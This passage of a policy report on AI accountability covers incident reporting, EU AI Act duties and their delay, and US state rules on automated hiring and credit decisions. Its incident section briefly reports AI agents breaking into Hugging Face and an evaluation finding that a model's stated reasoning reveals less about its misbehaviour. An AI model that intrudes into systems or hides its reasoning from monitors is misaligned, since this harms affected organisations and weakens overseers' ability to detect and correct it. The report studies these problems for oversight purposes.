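*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that reporting processes based on public information can't explain why an agent caused harm, because they lack material such as the user's prompts, the agent's stated reasoning and its browser history. Companies have good reasons to keep some of this private, so investigators would need a confidential way to get it.

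Journalists have filled some of the gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that Reuters established that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything. As with the story about the two employees, regulators learned something that a company might leave out of its own report. But newspapers depend on people willing to talk, and rogue agents are more newsworthy than a bookkeeper who didn't get an interview.

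### The Commission's questions

Regulators can also ask companies for information. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after deciding that the documents they had volunteered about the summer's incidents were insufficient, according to a Euronews article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November 2026 it became known that the Commission had asked for more information. Uuk reports that it wanted to know about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the companies' response, and about claims that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

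That last question affects every reporting duty, because providers notice misconduct partly by reading a model's stated reasoning. Fortune reports that OpenAI, in its own evaluations of its Astra model, found a substantial decline in how much this reasoning could reveal about possible misbehaviour. If the trend continues, providers could honestly report fewer incidents while more take place.

The Commission said in early December that it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, although legal experts had questioned whether the Act covers such failures. The Commission's questions were useful even with that dispute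 unresolved, but it knew to ask them only because the incidents were already public.

### Proving that a model caused the harm

OpenAI's records show which models broke into Hugging Face. Showing that a chatbot caused a suicide is much harder, because a transcript contains what the model wrote but not what the person would have done without it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. Some of them would die by suicide even if ChatGPT did not exist, and it may have helped others stay alive.

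The law can partly address this difficulty by requiring less proof for a report than for a penalty. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a "reasonable likelihood" that the system caused it. This seems right, because an authority uses a report only to decide where to look, while a court needs stronger evidence to order a company to pay damages.

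Providers could also produce better evidence of harm across many users. They already give randomly chosen groups different versions of a model to find out which one people prefer. The same comparison could show whether one version led to more conversations about suicide, even if nobody could identify a particular person it had harmed. Outsiders can't run this experiment, so a regulator would have to require it or obtain the results.

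Shared errors in hiring are even harder to detect. Someone would have to compare the records of several employers to discover that they had all rejected the same qualified people, and none of the reporting duties in the table requires this comparison.

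## What does European Union law require, and what has been enforced?

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems. The Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules on 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules, which contain most of the Act's requirements on fairness and human oversight, were due to apply the same day, but lawmakers postponed them in July. As a result, the Commission can now enforce duties on an AI company, but a firm that uses the company's model to screen job applicants currently has almost no duties under the Act.

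| Rules | Original date | Date since the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's powers over model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

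The Act also bans nine practices. The European Commission's list of them includes social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, but none of the bans covers ordinary CV screening.

### What every model provider must do

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the whole Act with the latest changes. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models have four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

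The documentation must describe how the provider obtained its training data and, where applicable, how it checked that data for bias, but this requirement sets no standard for doing either. Job applicants can't see the documentation. They can read the public summary, which might tell them that a model was trained on Reddit posts, but not what those posts said about older workers. The summary addresses only a little of the "documentation debt" that Bender and colleagues criticized.

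### The threshold for systemic risk

The most capable models have extra duties, because the Act treats them as posing a "systemic risk", meaning one that comes with their advanced capabilities and could do serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

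For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10^23, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would reach about three times the threshold. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and other attacks.

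The amount of computing is fairly easy to check and roughly indicates what a model can do, but not whether it is fair. GPT-3 falls far below the threshold, yet it associated most occupations more with men than with women.

### Does the Code of Practice cover discrimination?

The Act doesn't explain how to carry out most of these duties, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which was published in July 2025. According to the European Commission, its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all model providers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models pose a systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

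The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out how a provider decides which risks to assess:

1. The provider lists risks that its model might pose, drawing on a set of examples. Risks to non-discrimination are among them, as are risks to privacy and public mental health.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. The possible sources include "discriminatory bias" and a lack of explainability.
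3. It decides which risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.
4. Whatever it decides, it must also assess four specified risks. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

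A provider therefore has to consider discrimination, but may conclude that it isn't a systemic risk and assess it no further. The description of harmful manipulation does mention exploitation based on protected characteristics, which might cover a model that persuades older people to hand over their savings, but not one that gives their CVs lower scores.

Providers' best argument for leaving discrimination out is the requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities. In the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names and the much newer GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap, so a provider could argue that advanced capabilities do not produce bias. But the most capable models are likely to be used in many hiring products, where even a small bias would affect a lot of people.

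The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected to this approach before the Code was final. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) noted that the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk, while the draft made assessing them optional. It blamed a narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk is systemic only if advanced capabilities cause it. CDT's reading fits the preamble better, but the narrow one has some support in the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.

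The classification matters because the Code sets strict requirements for any risk that a provider does identify as systemic. The provider has to evaluate the model rigorously, for example with large enough samples and reproducible results. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, reduce it if not, keep monitoring the model after release and report to the AI Office. An assessment of discrimination done to this standard would be better than most of the audits New York employers have published.

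### Checking a hiring product for bias

The European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. Most of the duties for the product that rejected the invented bookkeeper would fall on its provider, the software firm that built it.

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires the firm to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also represent the people the product will assess, so testing it only on recent graduates would probably not be enough if the firm's customers receive many applications from people over 50. Article 10 doesn't specify a measure of fairness or an acceptable difference between groups, so the firm would have to choose between the conflicting measures itself.

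Article 10 concerns data, but bias can also come from a phrase in the system prompt or from an employer's cut-off score. Article 9 separately requires the firm to manage risks to fundamental rights, which should lead it to test the scores as well.

To compare ethnic groups, the firm needs to know each applicant's ethnicity, and EU law normally restricts the use of such data. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced the Act's earlier exception with a wider one, Article 4a. It lets providers and deployers of AI systems, and providers of models, use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary. They must first establish that they can't do this with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records. They must also protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the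 retention period ends.

These conditions affect which tests are practical. A correspondence experiment uses invented CVs and needs no sensitive data, so a firm would normally have to try that first. But it misses disparate impact, which gives the firm a reason to use real applicants' data as well. The ban on access by other parties could hinder an outside auditor, unless the law treats the auditor as working on the firm's behalf. If the firm deletes the data, it has to collect it again when the underlying model changes. Age and sex are not in the EU's special categories of data, so none of these conditions would stop the firm from checking for the kind of bias that may have kept the bookkeeper from getting an interview.

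Only providers of high-risk systems have to do this kind of bias check, though Article 4a permits others to look for bias.

### Instructions and human oversight

Article 13 requires the software firm to give employers instructions that describe the product's purpose, accuracy and known risks to fundamental rights. The instructions must also include the product's performance for particular groups "when appropriate", and information that helps to explain its output "where applicable". An employer could therefore learn that the product gives older applicants lower scores, but the firm could use either phrase to justify revealing less. A firm that can't explain the language model's scores might argue that it has no applicable information to provide.

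Article 14 requires the firm to design the product so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its results, stop it, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily. In the bookkeeper's case, the employer showed recruiters only candidates who scored 7 or more. If the product allowed no other view, it would probably break this rule, because recruiters can't overrule rejections they never see. If it also had a page listing the rejected candidates, the firm could argue that it had made oversight possible, even if no recruiter ever opened the page. The employer's own duties under Article 26 include putting competent people in charge of oversight and telling applicants that it uses the product.

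The firm will be able to assess its own compliance. Among the stand-alone high-risk uses, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, may currently need an assessment by an outside body. For hiring, the Act therefore relies more on the seller's own assessment than New York's law does, because New York requires an independent auditor. But the Act covers much more than impact ratios, and an authority can demand the firm's records later.

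### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before using a high-risk system, some deployers must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A bank that uses a language model to assess borrowers would have to do this assessment, as would a city council that uses one to screen job applicants, but an ordinary private employer would not.

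The deployer has to describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, whom this will affect, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for these assessments. Uuk reports that the AI Office developed it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and that the public can comment until 15 January 2027. Once it is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to their national authority. The duty to carry out the assessments starts on 2 December 2027.

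The 2026 amendments let deployers refer to or copy relevant parts of an assessment they have already done under data protection law. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, supports keeping the impact assessment but warns that this shortcut could narrow it to data protection risks. The worry is reasonable, because a bank could show that it stores bank statements securely without checking whether it refuses older borrowers more often. Still, making the bank write the same description twice would protect nobody, so the shortcut's effect depends largely on which questions the final template includes.

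Member states may be able to require more than the Act does. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for public bodies and that national authorities can go beyond it, whereas the duties on providers are the same across the EU. The Act also lets member states pass laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. A member state might use this provision to require assessments from private employers, although it may not cover job applicants, who aren't yet workers.

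### Why lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments were in force by 29 July 2026, four days before the rules for hiring and credit would have started to apply.

The amending law gives two main reasons. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. The law says these delays made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Standards matter because the Act uses terms like "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" without putting numbers on them. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without one, a small software firm would have had to guess how much bias testing was enough, and in some countries it might not have known which authority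 to ask.

Critics were more worried about weaker protections for people. According to a Mondaq timeline, the EU's data protection authorities supported simplifying the Act in January 2026 but called for stronger safeguards for fundamental rights. EDRi argues that the final text weakens or complicates several safeguards, including the limits on using sensitive data and the role of the bodies that protect fundamental rights.

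The case for some delay is fairly strong, since rules that nobody knows how to follow tend to produce paperwork. But standards bodies and governments caused much of the problem, and people like the bookkeeper must wait another 16 months for protection. The new dates are also fixed, so if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027.

### Questions but no fines

高 lists the four articles of the Act that give the Commission its powers over model providers. The Commission can demand documents and information, access and evaluate a model, order the provider to take corrective measures, and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also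 fine a company for refusing a request for information. These powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative and thinks the requests show that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

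Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Zhang Ying wrote in *Internet Law Review* that they went to more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though the Commission has not published the full list. None of these accounts mentions questions about discrimination. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine.

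The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 (Stan, 2026), roughly one for each company that received a request. The 2026 amendments entitle the office to "adequate resources" but leave the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

National authorities, which will supervise most high-risk systems, are further behind. Most countries had still not named a contact office in March 2026, seven months after the deadline. But the amendments made the AI Office responsible for many products whose maker also built the underlying model, and gave it powers to enter the maker's EU offices, copy its records and question its staff. For example, the AI Office would supervise a CV-screening product sold by OpenAI, but a national authority would supervise the same product if an independent firm built it on OpenAI's model. An employer using either product would normally answer to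 a national authority.

### A hiring product built on a bought model

The table shows how the Act applies to the product that rejected the bookkeeper, assuming that the AI company's model is above the systemic-risk threshold and that the software firm is a separate company.

| Duty | Who has it | December 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation and training-data summary | AI company | Yes, with extra time for older models | Yes |
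| Assessment of systemic risks | AI company | Yes, but it may leave out discrimination | The same |
| Checking data for bias | Software firm | No, though it may use sensitive data to do so | Yes |
| Instructions and design for human oversight | Software firm | No | Yes |
| Overseeing the product and telling applicants about it | Employer | No | Yes |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Employer | No | Only if it is a public body or provides public services |

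Discrimination law and the GDPR already give the bookkeeper some rights. But until December 2027, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to check whether this product treats older applicants fairly.

It is still unclear how Article 10 applies if the software firm trained nothing and only wrote a system prompt for a model it bought. Article 10 has a lighter rule for systems developed without techniques that involve training AI models, under which the provider has to examine only its test data, but this rule may not cover a firm that uses a model someone else trained. If it does, Article 10 doesn't require anyone to examine the pre-training text for bias, because the AI company is not the provider of a high-risk system. If it doesn't, the firm is responsible for an enormous amount of text that it has never seen. The lighter rule seems more workable, provided that the firm tests the finished product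 properly.

The Act partly deals with this by requiring a written agreement between the firm and the AI company that specifies the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. The 2026 amendments let authorities fine companies that break this rule. The two companies still have to agree on what is necessary, and a small firm has little bargaining power against a leading AI company. The firm might get a list of known weaknesses but not the access to the model's parameters that would let an auditor trace a bias to its source.

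An employer could also ask a general chatbot to rank CVs instead of buying specialist software. Giving the chatbot this high-risk purpose could make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties the software firm would have had. The chatbot's maker normally has to help a new provider comply, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that ignored such a statement would have to prove without the maker's help that the chatbot was suitable for hiring.

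When the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027, products already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly, and firms can keep selling them to new customers. On a literal reading, the exemption also removes the applicant's right to an explanation under Article 86. Only products intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, 2 August 2030. Software firms therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and change their products as little as possible afterwards.

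Facchini found that AI companies keep retiring their models, so a product built on one may not keep its exemption for long. The Act doesn't say whether replacing the language model counts as a significant change in the product's design. If it does, most of these exemptions could end within a year or two.

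## What do American states require?

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Colorado repealed a similar law before enforcing it, and the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as new rules in California. Both states use the term automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for software whose output replaces or influences decisions about people.

### Colorado's duty of care

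Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's original AI law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, calls it the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. The duty was to protect people from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination", which covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The hypothetical bookkeeper's employer would have needed a risk-management programme and impact assessments for its CV-screening product, and would have had to report any discrimination it found to the state attorney general.

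A duty of care requires sensible precautions, not a perfect result, so the software firm could have met it and still sold a product that gave older applicants lower scores. But the law, like the EU's Article 10, set no measure of fairness, so the firm could not have known how much testing was enough.

GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, says the law was replaced because industry and legislators doubted that this approach was feasible. Legislators spent two years and three sessions trying to amend the law, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), and in August 2025 they delayed it until 30 June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued to stop it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on 27 April a federal court blocked enforcement while the lawsuit was pending.

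The legislature passed SB 26-189 on 9 May, and Polis signed it five days later. It doesn't replace the 2024 law until January 2027, but Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the 2024 law over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described xAI's suit as still going on in October. The suit challenges the 2024 law, so a ruling would probably matter more to other states considering a duty of care than to Colorado.

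### What the new law requires

Colorado's new law drops the 2024 law's duty of care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. The 2024 law also gave rejected people the right to be told why, correct their data and appeal to a human. Legislators kept a version of these rights but removed most of the provisions meant to prevent discrimination.

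The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, though many insurers and health-care organisations are largely exempt. An employer that uses a covered hiring tool has four main duties:

1. Before using the tool, it must tell applicants about it. A prominent public notice is enough.
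2. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain how she can find out the tool's name, version and developer, and what kinds of personal data it used.
3. If she asks, it must tell her how to request her data and correct factual mistakes. She has no right to correct opinions, predictions or scores.
4. If she asks, it must offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence and not simply defer to the tool.

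The tool's developer must tell employers about its intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data used to train it. The developer must also notify them of significant updates, including changes to a model's parameters or default settings. Both the developer and the employer must keep relevant records for at least three years. These requirements provide part of the version record that Facchini proposed for audits. The developer's duties probably apply to the software firm that built the CV-screening product, but they may not apply to the AI company whose model the product uses. A company isn't a developer under the law if someone builds its component into a hiring tool without its actual knowledge.

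SB 26-189 also addresses whether a developer can be liable when an employer uses its tool to make discriminatory decisions, which Workday is contesting in federal court. In a case under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, a court can hold both the employer and the developer liable and must divide the fault between them. The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool as the developer intended or advertised. A contract can't make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. These rules would help the bookkeeper if she could prove discrimination, but the law doesn't help her prove it.

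A person who doesn't receive a required notice can't sue over it, because only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days a week, to oversee every covered employer, bank, landlord and school in the state.

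### When does a score influence a decision?

These duties apply only if the software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output affects the outcome and is more than a "de minimis" (trivial) factor. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes this as a higher bar than the 2024 test, which required only that the AI assist with the decision and be able to alter it. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complained that the bar was still much lower than California's.

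In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two ways to define a trivial factor. Under Standard 1, a model's output would be trivial only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, it could also be trivial if other factors played a significantly larger role. If a recruiter based 80% of her decision on her own reading of the CVs and 20% on a model's ranking, the ranking would not be trivial under Standard 1 but might be under Standard 2.

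Nobody can measure a recruiter's reasoning this precisely, so both versions included a presumption. The state would presume that the software had influenced the decision if it scored or ranked the applicant, the recruiter saw the result or the result determined what she saw, and the outcome was consistent with the result. The employer could then offer evidence against this. Under Standard 2, it could show that the recruiter had analysed substantial other information, understood the subject and had the authority to decide for herself.

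The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, supported Standard 2, which the department chose in its October draft, but opposed the presumption. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". A good recruiter and a good model will often choose the same people, so their agreement is weak evidence that one influenced the other. He also argued that the presumption would discourage employers from having people review decisions at all.

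The point about agreement is right, but it doesn't settle who should have to produce the evidence. The employer can record what its recruiter read and when, while a rejected applicant can't find this out. A recruiter could also write down her own choices before opening the ranking, which the notice lists under Standard 1 as a way to rebut the presumption. This would take very little work in a small competition, but considerably more with thousands of applicants.

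The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, called the proposed rules a positive step. But at the hearing on 26 October its lawyer, Kara Williams, warned that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility", EPIC reported. Standard 2 partly supports this worry, because an employer could argue that the recruiter's own judgement mattered much more than a ranking that had in fact decided which CVs she read carefully.

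*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. The rules keep the presumption for a rank or score that the employer reviewed before or during the decision. Staney, who writes about recruitment, says employers will need evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had and whether she could disagree with the software.

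### What must the employer explain?

SB 26-189 requires a description of the software's role but leaves the details to the attorney general. The August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require an employer to give the specific principal reasons for a rejection. If one of those reasons was a score, the employer would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. If the employer had inferred something about the applicant, such as her social class from her address and past jobs, it would have to tell her what it inferred.

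An employer would break the rule if it could not accurately explain why the tool had influenced the decision. The CFPB took a similar position on credit in its withdrawn circular. Both positions are difficult to apply because a model's stated reasoning may omit the real reason for a low score. To comply honestly, an employer might have to rerun the CV with changes. The department revised the rules before adopting them, so the final duty may be weaker.

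The Chamber objected to a related requirement in the October draft that let people request their final score or rank. Crenshaw argued that competitors or fraudsters could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. An applicant could learn almost nothing about a model with billions of parameters from one score, but someone who submitted thousands of invented CVs could learn a good deal. Limiting repeated requests would deal with that better than hiding the score from everyone.

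The right to a human review is of little use without the reasons for the decision. Kerry Thornhill argues in *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on the rules, that people must be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. The bookkeeper could easily show that the software had missed five years of her experience, but only if somebody told her that her experience was the problem.

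### California's higher threshold

California's rules come from its consumer privacy law and apply only to businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds: roughly $28 million in annual revenue, the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado's law has no such thresholds and also covers non-profit organisations.

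The software must also "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An employer can therefore avoid the rules by involving a recruiter who meets these three conditions.

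Standard 2 brought Colorado's rules closer to California's than CCIA's complaint suggests. Both states now consider whether the human reviewer understood the matter, looked at other information and had real authority. The main difference is that Colorado initially presumes that a score or ranking mattered.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations covered | Any size, including non-profits | Businesses above one of three thresholds |
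| Software covered | Materially influences a decision | Substantially replaces human decision-making |
| Notice before use | A public notice that the employer uses the tool | An account of how the tool works and of the applicant's rights |
| Information about a decision | Automatic after a rejection, within 30 days | On request |
| Way to challenge it | Correction of facts, and human review if commercially reasonable | Opt-out or human appeal, with an exception for some hiring tools |

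Under California's exception, an employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software solely to assess whether someone can do the job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. This gives the employer a reason to test the software for bias, because it would need evidence if anyone challenged its use of the exception. But a rejected applicant may struggle to bring a challenge, since she is unlikely to have that evidence.

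### One ranked list under both laws

Suppose the bookkeeper applies for a job at a large company. A language model ranks her 60th of 200 applicants. The recruiter looks at the list for five minutes, or 1.5 seconds per applicant, and invites the top ten to interviews without reading anyone else's CV.

In Colorado, this ranking would almost certainly count as a material influence. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* notes that under the draft rules, the presumption would apply to a recruiter who hired from the top of a ranked list. The employer would be very unlikely to rebut it with a cursory five-minute review. The employer would have to notify the bookkeeper before using the tool, explain the tool's role within 30 days of rejecting her, and tell her how to ask for a human review.

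Whether she got the review would depend partly on how much time reviews took. If each took half an hour, the employer would need 95 hours if all 190 rejected applicants asked for one, but only 9.5 hours if 19 did. Under the August draft, an employer that refused a review would have to prove with specific evidence that it was not commercially reasonable, which would be difficult for a large company if only 19 people had asked.

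The review might still not help her. In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer checks only that the software worked as intended. Someone could review the CV-screening product the same way and find that it ranked everyone as designed, even if the model had learned to rank older applicants lower.

In California, the recruiter's glance would probably not count as human involvement, because she didn't analyse the ranking or any other information. The employer would therefore have to tell the bookkeeper in advance how the tool worked, and give her access to information about its decision if she asked. The employer would also have to let her opt out or appeal, unless the hiring exception applied.

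If the recruiter had instead read all 200 CVs closely and used the ranking only as a check, California's rules would not apply. In Colorado, the employer might also avoid the new duties, but it would need evidence that she had done so. If the employer had only ten employees and little personal data, only Colorado's law would apply, however carelessly the recruiter had used the ranking.

A model that only summarises the CVs could fall outside SB 26-189, which excludes tools that people use solely to summarise information for human review. Its summary could still leave out an older applicant's recent training course or describe her as "set in her ways", and the recruiter might reject her without seeing the original CV. The draft defines an inference as including any opinion or characterisation, so the description might bring the tool back under the law. The omission probably wouldn't, and it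 would be harder to notice.

### Laws on effects, intent and dismissals

Other states have kept closer to ordinary discrimination law. Illinois's HB 3773, which took effect in January 2026, forbids employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against applicants or employees because of a protected trait. It also bans using zip codes as a stand-in for such traits, and requires employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. If the CV-screening product gave older applicants lower scores, an employer using it could break this law even if nobody intended to discriminate.

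The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since the same month, bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. The act would cover an employer that told a model to reject everyone over 50, but not one whose model had learned the same preference from its training text, which is the more likely problem with a language model. Companies gain certainty, since a firm that doesn't intend to discriminate doesn't have to worry about which measure of fairness a court will choose. Federal discrimination law still applies to employers in Texas.

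California's civil-rights rules on employment, in force since October 2025, are separate from its privacy rules on ADMT. They apply the state's existing bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact to automated hiring tools, and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. A court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results. The rules don't require testing, but an employer that hasn't tested has a weaker defence. If the bookkeeper lived in California, these rules would probably help her more than the ADMT rules, because they address discrimination directly.

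California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", bans employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Unions supported the bill. CalChamber, a business group, objected that its definitions were too broad or unclear for employers to follow, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The word "solely" could make the ban easy to evade, because an employer might comply just by having a manager approve every dismissal the software recommends.

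Newsom also signed a law requiring employers to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff. Connecticut introduced a similar requirement on 1 October, Mills reports. Governments could use these disclosures to count the jobs companies are replacing with AI, but the laws don't require anyone to test whether the software chose fairly whom to dismiss.

### Is notice a substitute for prevention?

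The best argument for Colorado's change is that legislators had required companies to prevent something nobody had agreed how to measure. A notice is much easier to define, and a small employer can post one without hiring a statistician. It also tells applicants that software will assess them, which they often don't know. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the new law moves the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

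That is a fair description of what happens to a rejected individual, but less so of what happens to groups. Suppose an employer has 100 older applicants and its biased product selects ten of them for interviews, when a fair one would have selected 20. Ten of the 90 rejected applicants then miss an interview because of the bias. Every rejection letter could accurately give a low score as the reason, and none of the 90 could tell whether she was one of those ten. Only a comparison between age groups would reveal the bias, and Colorado's new law doesn't require one.

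The 2024 law might not have exposed this bias either. New York City's experience shows that companies can comply with a law on bias without producing much useful information, and an impact assessment can become a form that nobody reads. But the 2024 law would at least have required the employer to look for discrimination before anyone complained. The new law leaves that work to rejected applicants, who have less information and money than the employer and are usually busy applying for other jobs.

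The disclosure requirement may also discourage developers from testing. They must disclose the "known limitations" of their tools, so a firm that never checks for age bias has no known age bias to disclose. The Department of Law seems to have noticed the problem, because it asked in August whether developers should have to describe their tests and results, or state that they had done none. Requiring this would be an easy improvement. It would not set a measure of fairness or restore the duty of care, but an employer comparing two products would know which firm had tested for bias.

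## What does the US federal government require, and what has it withdrawn?

Congress has passed no general law on discrimination by AI, so federal agencies rely on statutes written long before language models existed. In April 2023 four agencies announced that these statutes applied to automated systems. They were the CFPB, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against discrimination at work. A month later the EEOC warned employers that they could be liable for the disparate impact of hiring software even if another company had built it.

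The EEOC removed that guidance from its website in January 2025. The statutes are still in force, but the agencies now interpret them much more narrowly.

### The retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Donald Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Under this form of liability, an unjustified practice can be illegal because of its effects alone. Bank supervisors were among the first to respond. That August the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told its examiners to look only for disparate treatment, according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025).

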